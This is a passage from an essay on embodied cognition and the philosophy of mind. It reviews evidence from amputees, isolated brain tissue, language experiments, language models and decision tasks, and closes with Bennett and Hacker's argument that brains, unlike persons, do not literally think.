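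A follow-up, *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions*, has since changed part of the conclusion. In it, people born without arms again recognised mimed hand actions as efficiently as anyone else, but they were at a disadvantage when the conditions made the actions hard to recognise. Experience of moving an arm seems to provide useful extra information when eyesight alone is not quite enough.

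Research on paraplegia has also produced mixed results. *Embodying functionally relevant action sounds in patients with spinal cord injury* found that paraplegic patients recognised the sounds of leg actions as well as other people did. Earlier studies had found paraplegic patients less sensitive than other people to human movement in films that show only moving points of light.

When someone loses an arm as an adult, the brain seems to retain much of what decades of experience with the arm left there. The primary somatosensory cortex, a strip across the top of the brain, contains a map of the body in which the area for the hand is near the area for the face. Experiments on monkeys had suggested that when a hand is lost, the face area takes over the hand area. Most of the human evidence came from comparing amputees with other people, which can't show how any one person's map has changed.

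Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues (2025), in *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation*, solved this problem by studying three adults who were about to lose an arm. They scanned each person's brain twice before the operation and several times afterwards, for up to five years in one case. In the scanner, the participants tapped their fingers one at a time and pursed their lips. After the amputation, they tried to tap the fingers of the phantom hand, the missing hand they could still feel. The muscles in what was left of the arm contracted, which showed that the participants were trying to move the fingers rather than just imagining it.

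The maps hardly changed. The researchers trained a computer program to identify which finger a person was moving from scans made before surgery, then tested it on scans made after the amputation. It was right about 90% of the time for two participants and 67% for the third, who already had poor control of the hand before losing it. The brain area for the lips did not spread into the hand's area. The study had only three participants, and some measures suggested that the fingers had become slightly harder to tell apart. But the maps looked much like those of 26 other people who had lost an arm or hand an average of 23.5 years earlier. Kikkert, Kolasinski and colleagues (2016), in *Revealing the neural fingerprints of a missing hand*, had also found finger maps that persisted for decades.

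This is encouraging for engineers who want to read movement signals from the brain, but it complicates the asymmetry argument. If a woman's mind stays the same after she loses an arm, that may be because arms matter little to the mind, or because her brain still contains a detailed working model of the arm, built while she had one. Reilly and Sirigu (2011), in *Motor Cortex Representation of the Upper-Limb in Individuals Born without a Hand*, note that the vast majority of people born without a limb report no phantom, so having once had the limb evidently affects whether a person feels one.

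### Brain tissue without a body

A direct test of the argument would keep a brain awake without a body. Nobody has done this to a person, but researchers have tried to revive the brains of pigs. In 2019 Zvonimir Vrselja and colleagues at Yale pumped a blood substitute through pig brains for six hours, starting four hours after death. Their machine imitated the pulse of a heartbeat and cleaned the fluid as a dialysis machine would, according to *Evaluating the translational value of postmortem brain reperfusion technology*. Small blood vessels began working again and cells used energy. *Precautionary Principle and Post-Mortem Brain Resuscitation* also reports that a few neurons could still pass signals when the team tested them separately.

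The brains never showed electrical activity across the whole cortex, and *The Neurology of Death and the Dying Brain* takes this to rule out consciousness. That is probably right, but the experiment does not show whether a brain needs a body to think. The brains had gone four hours without oxygen, and the fluid contained a drug that suppresses the firing of neurons, so either could explain the missing activity. The survival of cells also does not show that a brain could think on its own, because cells can be alive without producing a working mind.

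Later experiments of this kind have sustained electrical activity for longer. In a 2024 study, *Liver protects neuron viability and electrocortical activity in post-cardiac arrest brain injury*, a team connected isolated pig brains to a machine that circulated a fluid based on whole blood. Neurons and electrical activity in the cortex survived better in brains that shared the circuit with a pig's liver, so a brain needs more from the rest of the body than a pump and a supply of oxygen.

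Some living people also have large pieces of isolated cortex in their heads. In an operation called hemispherotomy, surgeons disconnect a hemisphere, or a large part of one, to stop a child's seizures, but leave the tissue in place with its blood supply. Could the isolated tissue have experiences that nobody can ask about?

Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025), in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, recorded brain waves from ten awake children before the operation and between six months and three years after it. They measured how power, the strength of the waves, falls as the waves get faster, which roughly follows the formula

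P(f) = c × fᵏ

where f is the frequency, c is a constant and k is a negative number called the spectral exponent. If k is −1, waves at 10 cycles per second have a tenth of the power of waves at 1 cycle per second. If k is −2, they have a hundredth. A more negative exponent therefore means that slow waves dominate, as they do in deep sleep and under anaesthesia.

The exponent of the isolated cortex became more negative in all ten children. The researchers compared this exponent with recordings from 44 healthy children who napped during the day. On average, the isolated cortex matched deep sleep, while the connected side of the same child's brain matched wakefulness. Seven of the children had a whole isolated hemisphere, so by this measure about half of their cortex was asleep while they were awake. The isolated area was smaller in the other three.

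This measure has correctly classed people with locked-in syndrome as conscious, unlike the monitor that gave paralysed doctors the same readings as anaesthetised patients. That makes it more trustworthy, but not conclusive. People woken from deep sleep sometimes report dreams, and children with a genetic condition called Angelman syndrome are awake and responsive despite very strong slow waves. Activity in the diseased cortex had also been somewhat slow before the operation. Colombo and colleagues conclude only that awareness in the isolated tissue is probably reduced or absent.

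Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026), in *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, are more open to the possibility that an isolated hemisphere is conscious. The default-mode network is a set of brain regions whose activity rises and falls together, especially when people daydream or remember. In eight isolated hemispheres, activity in these regions still rose and fell together, but its usual tendency to fall when activity in certain other regions rises had weakened. Bauer and colleagues argue that the network is necessary for consciousness but not sufficient, so finding it doesn't establish that these hemispheres are conscious.

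Even that may give the network too much weight. Colombo and colleagues point out that the network can persist through deep sleep, anaesthesia and coma, and can break down in people having vivid experiences on psychedelic drugs. Both teams suggest that a better test would be to stimulate the isolated cortex with a magnetic pulse and see how complex its response is.

Losing contact with the rest of the brain is enough to explain the isolated cortex's sleep-like state. The surgeons cut it off from the brainstem and the thalamus, which keep the cortex awake, as well as from the body. The other hemisphere lost its links to the isolated one but kept its links to these deeper structures, and its waves did not slow significantly. So even if the isolated cortex is unconscious, that doesn't show that brain tissue can't think without a body. Nobody knows how an undamaged brain, brainstem included, would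 behave without one.

### What the body still supplied

All the patients who could report their thoughts had hearts and livers that still worked. When a heart suddenly stops, consciousness disappears within 30 seconds, according to *Circulatory Arrest, Brain Arrest and Death Determination*. Less drastic changes in the body also affect the mind. A diabetic who takes too much insulin can become confused or aggressive as her blood sugar falls. An underactive thyroid gland can make people slow and depressed, and a bladder infection can leave an elderly man unsure what year it is. In each case, a problem outside the brain changes thought, mood or character, which the second premise says people mostly keep.

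A defender of the asymmetry argument can reply that these illnesses affect the mind only by affecting the brain. If the diabetic's brain somehow got enough sugar while the rest of her body ran short, she would presumably think clearly. A lesion in the frontal lobes, however, can change a person's character without first changing anything in the arms or the liver. This reply clarifies the vague conclusion to mean that the rest of the body affects the mind through the brain, while the brain can affect the mind without acting through the rest of the body.

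Medicine supports the view that the body affects the mind indirectly, through the brain. Doctors can replace the work of the lungs with a ventilator, the kidneys with dialysis and the pancreas with injections, and the patient remains recognisably the same person, but no device can replace the work of a frontal lobe. An indirect cause is still a cause, though, and a patient on a ventilator still depends on what lungs do, even if a machine does it. The brain can also affect the mind indirectly. If James was even partly right about fear, a frightened person's brain speeds up the heart, and feeling the heart race makes the fear worse.

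The people in these cases also had earlier experience of using their bodies. Smith had moved and breathed for decades before his colleagues paralysed him, and Waterman had 19 years of ordinary feeling to draw on when he planned a step. Even people born without arms grew up using their feet and mouths to handle things. A child who had never moved or felt anything might not learn what a boulder is, let alone that an iron bar could shift it.

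## Whether the body is part of thinking

Adults who lose the use of their bodies can usually still think, so people might need the body only while they are learning to think. Or the body might keep doing some of the thinking for as long as it works.

### Shapiro and the separability thesis

Lawrence Shapiro named the separability thesis in order to attack it. The thesis holds that a humanlike mind does not require any particular kind of body. If this is true, someone who knew exactly how a Martian reasoned and remembered could not infer from that whether it had two legs or ten. *Corkscrews and kites; vats and bodies*, a short commentary on Shapiro's work, distinguishes two versions of the thesis. In one, the mind is like a computer program that could run in any sort of body. In the other, the brain does all the thinking and the body feeds it signals, like an antenna.

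Shapiro (2004), in *The Mind Incarnate*, tests the thesis as a scientist would, against the rival hypothesis that minds and bodies fit each other closely, and concludes that the evidence favours the rival. Shapiro (2007), in *The Embodied Cognition Research Programme*, gives hearing as an example. A sound from the left reaches the left ear slightly before the right one, and the brain uses the delay to judge where the sound came from. If we ignore the curve of the head, the delay is

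t = d sin θ / c

where d is the distance between the ears, θ is the angle between the sound and straight ahead, and c is the speed of sound, about 340 metres a second. With ears 20 cm apart, a sound at 30° produces a delay of 0.29 milliseconds. In a head twice as wide the delay is 0.59 milliseconds, which in the narrower head would mean that the sound came from directly to one side. A scientist who knew how a brain turned delays into directions could therefore work out how far apart the ears were, and according to the separability thesis that should be impossible.

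The brain can adjust, though, as it must while a child's head grows, so heads of many widths allow good hearing as long as the brain matches them. We can also predict one thing from another without the first being part of the second. A detective can work out the size of a shoe from a footprint, but the shoe isn't part of the footprint. Sirgiovanni, in a review of *The Mind Incarnate*, makes the related objection that someone can describe the mind without mentioning the body and still believe that no mind could exist without a body. The example of the ears counts against explanatory separation, at least for hearing, but it doesn't settle whether the body is part of the mind or only a cause of what happens in it.

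The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts the claims of embodied cognition into three main themes, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another. The first claim is that the body shapes which concepts people form, so that creatures who didn't stand upright might not think of happiness as being "up". The second is that the body does work that the brain would otherwise have to do by representing the world. For example, the width of the head creates a delay between a sound reaching one ear and the other, which helps to locate the sound. The third and boldest claim is that the body is part of thinking and not only a cause of it, as baking powder is part of a scone but the oven that makes it rise is not.

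### Whether concepts depend on bodies

The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argue that people learn most concepts through metaphor. A child who knows what a race is can learn what an election is by thinking of the candidates as runners. Not every concept can be learned from another, so some must come first, and Lakoff and Johnson think these come from moving a human body around. They doubt that a spherical creature living outside any gravitational field could understand "up". They may be right, but nobody can test such a creature, and any difficulty it had might come from the lack of gravity rather than from its shape, since children who are never able to stand also learn what "up" means.

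Experiments on language offered firmer support. In 2002 the psychologists Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak asked 35 people to judge whether sentences made sense, and to answer by moving a hand towards or away from themselves. People responded faster when the movement matched the sentence, for example when they moved their hand towards themselves after a sentence about someone handing them a pen. The effect was 155 milliseconds, against an average response time of 1,766 milliseconds. This suggested that people understand a sentence about an action partly by rehearsing the action.

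Morey, Kaschak and colleagues (2021), in *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)*, repeated a version of this experiment in 18 laboratories, with 1,278 people in the final analysis. They fixed their methods in advance, and both of the original researchers took part. No laboratory found a reliable effect. Native English speakers took the following average times to start moving:

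| | Hand moves towards the body | Hand moves away |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence describes action towards the reader | 1,928 ms | 1,929 ms |
| Sentence describes action away from the reader | 1,941 ms | 1,942 ms |

The two matching combinations average 1,935 milliseconds, and so do the two that don't match.

*Embodied Processing at Six Linguistic Granularity Levels*, a consensus paper, points out that in almost every English-speaking laboratory people fell into two clusters, one faster when the movement matched and one slower. The procedure was also complicated, since the signal for which way to move could change from one sentence to the next. Perhaps two real and opposite effects cancelled out. But the original theory gave no reason to expect many people to be slower when the movement matched, so this explanation needs its own evidence.

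Morey and colleagues don't think their result refutes embodied cognition, because other evidence links language to movement. For example, reading the word "kick" activates areas of the motor cortex that control the leg. The psychologists Bradford Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza suggest that this activity is a by-product of understanding. On their account, a person understands the word and thinks of moving a leg, and the activity then spreads to the motor cortex. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that magnetic stimulation of these areas can affect how well people understand such words. This is harder to explain if the activity is a by-product, because interfering with a by-product shouldn't affect understanding.

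The motor cortex is part of the brain, so if it helps people understand the word "kick", then understanding depends on more of the brain than we might have thought, but it could happen without the leg itself. The philosopher Shaun Gallagher complains in The Philosophers' Magazine that theories of this kind keep the word "embodied" while replacing the body with its representation in the brain, and he calls the people who hold them "body snatchers".

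### Concepts without a body

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, allow a different kind of test because they learn mostly from text, without a body. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared four models' ratings of about 4,400 words with earlier ratings by people on the same scales. The scales included how pleasant a word is, how strongly it is associated with smell, and how much it involves the hands or legs.

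According to Ciaccio and Rinaldi's (2025) summary in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, the models matched people best on features with no direct link to the senses or movement, less well on the senses, and worst on movement. This is roughly what we would expect if people learn about smells by smelling and about kicking by kicking, and their writing captures only some of what they learn.

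The results from Xu and colleagues are weaker evidence that concepts need a body. Two of the models, GPT-4 and Gemini, had learned from images as well as text, and they did better than the others on features related to vision. They had no more of a body than the others, so the improvement came from more varied information. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* also describes a study in which researchers trained a model on some of the human ratings for the senses and movement, and its performance improved substantially even though it still had no body. All four models that Xu and colleagues tested are also now several generations old.

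For a newer study, *The Grounding Gap* (2026), researchers asked 21 models to list properties of abstract concepts, as psychologists had asked people to do. The models' answers differed greatly and consistently from people's. This fits the long-standing argument by defenders of embodied cognition that people understand even abstract ideas partly through what they have felt and done. But the answers may also differ because companies train chatbots to answer in a certain style. The researchers also looked inside two models and found evidence of features related to the senses and movement, internal states and social life, so models may have some of the knowledge that their answers lack.

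### When the body saves the brain work

Clark (2008) describes a machine with curved feet, a springy heel and arms linked to its legs that walks steadily because of how its parts swing. Engineers once thought a computer had to control walking joint by joint, but the shape and weight of this machine's limbs replace calculations that an ordinary robot's computer has to make. Morris (2010), in *Empirical and Phenomenological Studies of Embodied Cognition*, gives a similar example in animals: a cockroach's springy legs steady it after a blast of air, too quickly for its nerves to be responsible.

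Morris concludes that the brain does not move the body like a puppet, and he is right about walking. Contrary to the popular view, the brain does not decide every detail of even a walk across a room. But a spring can steady a leg without thinking, and Shapiro points out that a traditional psychologist can accept Morris's conclusion about walking and still deny that walking is an interesting kind of thinking.

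Clark and the philosopher Josefa Toribio call some tasks "representation-hungry" because they involve things that aren't present. One example is imagining what would happen if you sawed through a tree from the other side. Another is the woman's thinking of using a lever to move the boulder. She had no bar in her hands when she thought of it, so no swing of her arms or springiness in her legs could take the place of representing one.

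### Where the brain's traffic goes

If the body sometimes does work for the brain, we need a way to decide whether they form one system or two. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon introduced a useful concept for this in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He calls a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within its parts are much stronger than the interactions between them.

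His example is a building that loses no heat to the outside. Good insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Simon writes rᵢⱼ for the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j for each degree of difference between them. This rate is large within a room, small across the wall between two rooms, and zero for cubicles that don't touch. Suppose there are two rooms, A and B, with two cubicles each, and that heat passes between cubicles in the same room 100 times as easily as between the rooms. With rates of 1 and 0.01 an hour, the temperatures to the nearest degree would be:

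| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 °C | 20 °C | 24 °C | 30 °C |
| After 3 hours | 15 °C | 15 °C | 27 °C | 27 °C |
| After 2 weeks | 21 °C | 21 °C | 21 °C | 21 °C |

For the first few hours, we can predict what happens in room A while almost ignoring room B. Over two weeks, room B matters, but only through its average temperature, and one thermometer in each room is enough.

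The brain's relation to the liver and lungs is much like this. A ventilator can do the work of the lungs because the brain depends on the total amount of oxygen it gets, not on what each air sac is doing. Hunger may work in a similar way. Gallagher cites a 2011 study in which judges ruled favourably about 65% of the time early in the day, almost never just before lunch, and about 65% of the time again afterwards. He takes this to show that the body affects reasoning. Perhaps it does, though the judges may also have heard weaker cases before their breaks. If hunger did cause the effect, a single measure of how hungry a judge was would be enough to explain it.

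In *Mind embodied and embedded*, the philosopher John Haugeland used ideas from systems analysis, including Simon's, to argue for the "intimacy" of mind, body and world. His best-known example is driving from Berkeley to San Jose. He picks the right road, stays on it and gets off at the end. Because the road guides him the whole way, he counts it as part of the system that finds San Jose. He thinks that where information passes back and forth this densely, dividing the system at the skull explains nothing, because it separates parts that only work together.

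The brain and eyes seem to work closely together in reading, because each affects the other many times within a few seconds. A reader's eyes stop about four times a second, jump ahead, and go back when a sentence stops making sense. What she has understood so far affects where she looks next, which determines what she can understand.

Catching a ball fits even better. Let v be the ball's horizontal speed, t the time since it was hit, g the acceleration due to gravity, and α the angle at which a fielder has to look up to see it. If we ignore air resistance, and the fielder is standing where the ball will come down to eye level, then

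tan α = gt / 2v

so tan α rises at a steady rate. If v is 15 metres a second, it rises by about 0.33 every second. If the ball is going to pass over her head, tan α rises faster and faster, and if it is going to fall short, the rise slows down. She can therefore catch the ball by running so as to keep the rise steady, without ever working out where it will land. Her legs change what her eyes see, which changes what her legs do next.

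An explanation limited to her brain would leave out why the signals from her eyes changed as they did. But Haugeland goes too far if he means that drawing a boundary at the skull never helps explain anything. H.M. could not remember new events because a surgeon had removed tissue from his brain. Clark also objects that two things can exchange a lot of information and still have a boundary between them. The cable between a computer and its screen carries a huge amount of information, yet we can unplug the screen and connect another. Similarly, people can read without moving their eyes if a computer flashes the words one at a time in the same place, although they then need another way to go back to earlier words.

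### A test for being a part

The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa think it is a fallacy to conclude that the body is part of thinking because it interacts so much with the brain. A spinning bowling ball interacts with the floor of the alley, but the spinning does not extend into the floor. Likewise, a process in the body might constantly interact with thinking without being part of it. Defenders of embodied cognition reply that they never claimed every interaction was enough, and that something can be part of a thinking system even if no thinking happens inside it, as with a single neuron.

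The philosopher Carl Craver proposed a test in 2007, which he called mutual manipulability. Something is part of what a larger system does if changing the part changes the whole activity, and changing the whole activity changes the part. We can try this on a woman reading:

| | What happens to her reading if we change this? | What happens to this if we change her reading? |
|---|---|---|
| Heart | It ends within seconds if her heart stops | A frightening story may speed up her heart |
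| Eye muscles | She can't follow a line if they stop working | Harder text brings longer stops and more looking back |
| Hand | Very little, apart from turning pages | Very little |

The hand fails the test that the eye muscles pass, but it does better in other activities. When the woman gave the bar small shoves to feel how the boulder rocked, holding her hand still would have spoiled the investigation, and she would have needed different shoves to answer a different question about the boulder. That doesn't make hands part of thinking in general, since paralysed volunteers think perfectly well.

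The heart also seems to pass the test, at least when the book is exciting, though most people would say that it only keeps the reader alive. One way to exclude it is to ask how specific the changes are. Where the reader's eyes stop affects which words she takes in, and a difficult word affects how long they stay there, but nobody could tell from her pulse which word she was reading.

Craver's mutual manipulability test has a deeper problem because it relies on Woodward's idea of an intervention, which must affect its target only through the supposed cause. If eye movements are part of reading, nobody can affect them only by changing the reading, because some of the change in the reading is itself a change in the eye movements. In *Constitution and Causation in Mechanisms*, Kistler (2025) accepts that Woodward's requirements make mutual manipulability impossible between a whole and its parts,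 and examines two other ways to test whether something is a part.

Craver, Glennan and Povich developed a new version in 2021 in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*. Baumgartner and Casini criticise both versions in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*. According to *Rethinking interlevel experiments*, the new version avoids the contradiction but turns being a part into a kind of causal mediation, which means lying on the causal path between the start and end of a process.

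If that is correct, the answer depends on where reading starts. If it starts when she looks at the page, her eye muscles are part of it. If it starts when signals leave the eye, the muscles are less obviously part of it, although the brain keeps sending signals to them and getting new ones back. So the dispute is partly about what to call reading, which no experiment can settle. Experiments can still show that the eye muscles make a specific difference and the heart doesn't.

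### Gut feelings and the Iowa gambling task

The body might also take part in decisions. Antonio Damasio, who described the accountant EVR, proposed that the feeling of a bodily reaction, such as sweating or a tight stomach, steers people away from choices like those that hurt them before. He calls these reactions somatic markers, from the Greek for "body". Someone without them might know all the facts and still spend hours choosing a restaurant.

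To test this, Antoine Bechara, Damasio and their colleagues developed the Iowa gambling task, in which people draw 100 cards from four decks without knowing what each deck pays. Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data*, set out the payments for the first ten cards:

| | Deck A | Deck B | Deck C | Deck D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win on every card | $100 | $100 | $50 | $50 |
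| Losses | Five, $1,250 in all | One of $1,250 | Five of $50 | One of $250 |
| Result after ten cards | −$250 | −$250 | +$250 | +$250 |

In a card game, healthy people started with the decks that paid $100 and gradually moved to better ones. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex kept choosing the $100 decks. Healthy people also began to sweat slightly as they chose, while the patients' skin responses stayed low. Bechara and colleagues concluded that unconscious feelings guided healthy people before they knew which decks were good.

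Tiago Maia and James McClelland suspected that the original researchers' vague questions had missed some of what people knew. In 2004 they asked 20 people specific questions, such as what each deck would pay on average. By the time these people were choosing well, they already had a good idea of which decks were better, so their choices could be explained without an unconscious feeling. Maia and McClelland didn't claim to have refuted Damasio, since a player can know that a deck is bad and also sweat at the thought of it. But the original experiment no longer showed that the sweating was necessary for choosing well.

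Chiu and colleagues doubt that people play as wisely as either side assumed. When Maia and McClelland repeated the original method with another 20 people, they drew on average 27 cards from deck B, which loses money overall, and 28 from deck D, which makes money. Chiu and colleagues conclude that players prefer frequent wins and neglect the total. This may be a little unfair, since the averages include early cards, when nobody could know better. The first eight cards of deck B only win, so a sensible player would be $800 up before seeing any reason to avoid it.

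*Emotion, rationality, and decision-making* reports that defenders of the somatic marker hypothesis point to other kinds of evidence, and that the markers need not be unconscious or replace reasoning. By contrast, *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* argues that bodily responses play no important part in producing emotions.

Even if Damasio is right, the task provides little evidence that the body is part of deciding, because the patients had damaged brains but ordinary bodies. Damasio also allows for an "as-if" loop, in which the brain reproduces the effect of a bodily reaction without the reaction. According to *Unconscious knowledge*, he and his colleagues think this happens more often than not. Once the brain has learned what a tight stomach feels like, a person could then make most decisions without the stomach tightening. Morris, following Gallagher,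 objects that this reduces the body to its representation in the brain.

### The brain in a vat

Philosophers have long imagined a brain kept alive in a vat of fluid while a computer sends its nerves the signals a body would have sent. If that brain thought and felt as before, thinking would seem to need only a brain. Morris considers this a misguided abstraction. He points to experiments at McGill University in which people could hardly move and had very little to see, hear or touch, and their thinking became severely disturbed. But those people still had bodies. They lacked varied experience, which the computer would supply.

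The neuroscientist Diego Cosmelli and the philosopher Evan Thompson have a better objection. They ask what the vat would have to do:

1. It would have to supply oxygen, sugar and hormones and remove waste, and keep adjusting all of these as the brain's activity changed.
2. The brain would send signals to muscles it no longer had. The vat would have to answer with the right signals from missing eyes, skin and joints, quickly enough for the brain to go on acting.
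3. Anything that did all this would be a substitute body.
4. So the story replaces the body and doesn't show that a brain can do without one.

The first step is well supported, since the isolated pig brains stayed active longer when they shared a circuit with a liver.

An opponent can accept every step and draw a different conclusion. If a machine can take the body's place, then thinking requires certain functions, but it doesn't require this body, or any flesh, to perform them. Similarly, patients on dialysis show that people can live without working kidneys, even though the machine is in effect a substitute kidney.

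This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that only a living human body will do, but it doesn't show that the body is merely a cause of thinking. A car's wheels are replaceable and are still parts of the car, and if surgeons could swap a neuron for a tiny chip, nobody would conclude that the neuron had never been part of the brain. The same point limits the earlier test for the woman's shoves at the boulder, which was whether another source could supply the same information. A substitute might leave her thinking unchanged because the shoves had only informed it, or because they had been part of it and the substitute now played that part.

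It may be more useful to ask how much of the body a machine would have to copy to support a brain in a vat. To replace the heart, it would only have to move blood, which a pump could do without looking or working like a heart. To give the brain the experience of catching a ball, the machine's computer would need a detailed model of a body, if not an actual body. It would have to work out how a runner with legs of a certain length moves and how the ball looks from each place she reaches. If the brain were only doing long division, the computer could leave out nearly all of this.

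## Whether the brain acts or the person does

The neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker think that a brain cannot do long division, because calculating is something people do. On their view, a brain in a vat could not do it either, though it is natural to say that it could. If they are right, many popular and scientific explanations of behaviour wrongly credit the brain with what the person did.

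### The argument from behaviour

Neuroscientists often write as if brains were people. Francis Crick wrote that the brain believes things and Antonio Damasio that it makes decisions, to take two examples from a list in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. In a 2003 book, Bennett and Hacker named this the mereological fallacy, from the Greek for "part", because it ascribes to a part of a person what is true only of the whole person. Their argument has four steps:

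1. Words such as "decides", "wants" and "believes" get their meaning partly from the behaviour that entitles us to use them. Someone who had no idea how a thirsty man might behave wouldn't know what "wants a drink" means.
2. So it makes sense to apply these words literally only to something that can behave in such ways.
3. Living people and other animals can, but a brain can't reach for a glass, ask for water or look disappointed when there isn't any.
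4. So "the brain wants a drink", taken literally, makes no sense.

Bennett and Hacker think that saying a brain wants a drink is senseless rather than false, much like saying that the number seven is asleep. No experiment could confirm or refute it. If it were false, it would at least be possible for a brain to want a drink. On their view, paralysed volunteers can want a drink even though they can't show it at the time, because they are the kind of creature that normally does.

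*Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle* (Bennett and Hacker, 2006) traces the idea to Aristotle, who wrote that saying the soul is angry is like saying that it weaves or builds, and that it is better to say that a man does these things with his soul. Ludwig Wittgenstein held that only a human being, or something that behaves like one, can see or be blind. In 1971 the philosopher Anthony Kenny described a related mistake, the homunculus fallacy, named after the Latin for "little man". If we explain how a woman sees a boulder by saying that something in her head looks at a picture of it, we then have to explain how that thing sees.

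Balderas Rosas (2014), in *Homunculi, the mereological fallacy and crypto-dualism*, notes that Descartes warned his readers not to imagine another pair of eyes inside the brain, but then suggested that the soul could look at the pictures there. Early leaders of neuroscience, including Wilder Penfield, were dualists. Bennett and Hacker think modern neuroscientists got rid of the soul but kept the rest of Descartes's scheme, giving the soul's jobs to the brain.

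The name "mereological fallacy" is a little misleading. Bennett and Hacker deny that a brain can think mainly because it doesn't behave like a person, and its being part of a person matters much less. They say that an aeroplane flies and its engines don't, but they accept that a leg can hurt, so some psychological words apply to parts. They also deny that computers literally calculate, although a computer isn't part of a person.

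### Searle and the rules for using words

The philosopher John Searle objects that Bennett and Hacker confuse the evidence for a mental state with the state itself. Crying out is evidence of pain but isn't the pain itself, so, he argues, we can't use the rules for the word "pain" to work out what is able to feel it. Humphries, in *Do Brains Think?*, replies that Bennett and Hacker never equated the two, since they say an animal can be in pain without showing it.

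That answers the charge of behaviourism, but not the worry behind it. After a hemispherotomy, a child's isolated cortex can't cry or reach for anything. A surgeon could reasonably want to know whether that tissue feels pain, but if Bennett and Hacker are right, the question makes no sense. Colombo and colleagues recorded its brain waves partly to find out whether it might be aware of anything.

Searle's own view, that a person is an embodied brain, also has odd results. Bennett and Hacker point out that, strictly speaking, a man who thinks he weighs 160 pounds would then weigh about three. They prefer to say that he is a living human being and that his brain is one part of him. Searle could reply that the man weighs 160 pounds because his body does, but then "he" no longer means only the brain.

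Searle also argues that consciousness takes place in the brain just as digestion does in the stomach. Bennett and Hacker answer that anyone who opens a stomach can see food being digested, whereas to see thinking we should look at a chess player. In *Neuroscience and Philosophy*, a review of the debate, Sage finds this unimpressive because scientists study many processes that nobody can see with the naked eye, such as those of the immune system.

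Humphries thinks the best objection comes from the philosopher W. V. Quine, who denied that we can sharply separate questions about meaning from questions about fact. The word "atom" once meant something that nobody could divide. When physicists split one, they changed what they meant by "atom" rather than conclude that they had been talking nonsense. Neuroscientists might have similar reasons to change what they mean by "decide", so the way people use the word now can't permanently rule out saying that brains decide. But neuroscientists would have to say what the new meaning is.

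### Dennett's simpler parts

The philosopher Daniel Dennett agrees that brains don't have beliefs in the full sense. But the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science quotes him as saying that parts of the brain do things "strikingly like guessing, deciding, believing", and he thinks the likeness is close enough to justify extending those words to them.

Dennett explains an ability by dividing it among parts that can each do less than the whole. To recognise the word "bar", for example, a reader has to recognise three letters, and to recognise each letter she has to distinguish lines at different angles. At the lowest level, cells respond more to a vertical line than to a sloping one. Kenny's little man explained nothing because he could see as well as the person he was supposed to explain. Dennett's little men are less capable at each level, until the work can be done by a mechanism and described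 without the word "recognise".

Bennett and Hacker accept that a belief can be partial. A small girl who thinks the cat is under the sofa may not be able to say much about it, but she can toddle over and look, which no part of her brain can do. They also think Dennett's way of talking can hide the lack of an explanation. Scientists have said, for example, that when a split-brain patient draws a dollar sign but says it was a question mark, one hemisphere doesn't know what the other saw. The severed fibres already explain part of this behaviour, and Bennett and Hacker argue that calling a hemisphere ignorant adds nothing.

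They are right about the split-brain patient. Without leaving anything out, we can say instead that signals about the dollar sign reached the hemisphere that controls the left hand but not the one that controls speech.

But statements about what the brain does aren't always empty. Suppose a scientist says that a fielder's brain calculates where the ball will land. If that is true, the fielder should be able to point to the landing place soon after the ball is hit, even while standing still. If she instead only keeps adjusting her run to what she sees, she may not know where the ball will land until she gets there. The two accounts predict different behaviour, so the scientist's statement could be false, and only a statement that makes sense can be false. Bennett and Hacker could insist on rewording it, but the new wording would have to preserve the prediction.

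### Literal claims and figures of speech

The philosopher Carrie Figdor goes further than Dennett. Biologists report that neurons prefer some stimuli to others, that fruit flies decide and that bacteria communicate. In *On the proper domain of psychological predicates*, Figdor argues that we should take such reports literally unless there is a reason not to. In her view, humans aren't the standard for deciding just because we learned about deciding from humans first. According to a review of her book *Pieces of Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she doesn't claim to know whether neurons really predict anything, only that "predict" means the same for a neuron as for a child.

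Defenders of the literal reading rely partly on mathematical models that fit both people and much simpler things. In one common kind of model, evidence for each option adds up until it reaches a threshold. If the threshold is 10 points and each glance adds 2 on average, a choice takes about five glances, and weaker evidence makes it slower. The model describes something real that a person and a group of neurons may share. However, a pendulum and an electrical circuit can also share an equation, and nobody thinks the circuit swings. A shared equation is a reason to look for a shared process, but it doesn't show that the same word applies to both.

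A 2022 proposal would make much of this argument unnecessary by treating "brain" in these sentences as a figure of speech for the whole person, as "my new wheels" can mean my new car. For example, the neuroscientist Chris Frith wrote that the brain assumes light comes from above and uses this rule to decide whether a shaded spot is hollow or bulging. To support this, he invited readers to look at some spots and notice what they saw, rather than presenting a brain scan. Since his evidence was about people, it is charitable to take his conclusion as being about people too.

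The 2022 proposal works well for Frith's sentence but badly for sentences about neurons. A scientist who says that a cell prefers vertical lines has recorded from the cell, and doesn't mean that the person or animal it belongs to likes vertical lines. So the proposal justifies many of the phrases that Bennett and Hacker complained about, but it doesn't explain Figdor's cases.

### Tissue that belongs to nobody

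Brain organoids are small clusters of human brain cells that scientists grow in the laboratory to study disease. Van Till and Bunnik (2024) argue in *The End of Personification* that people who compare them to human beings commit the mereological fallacy, and so make unjustified assumptions about how we ought to treat organoids.

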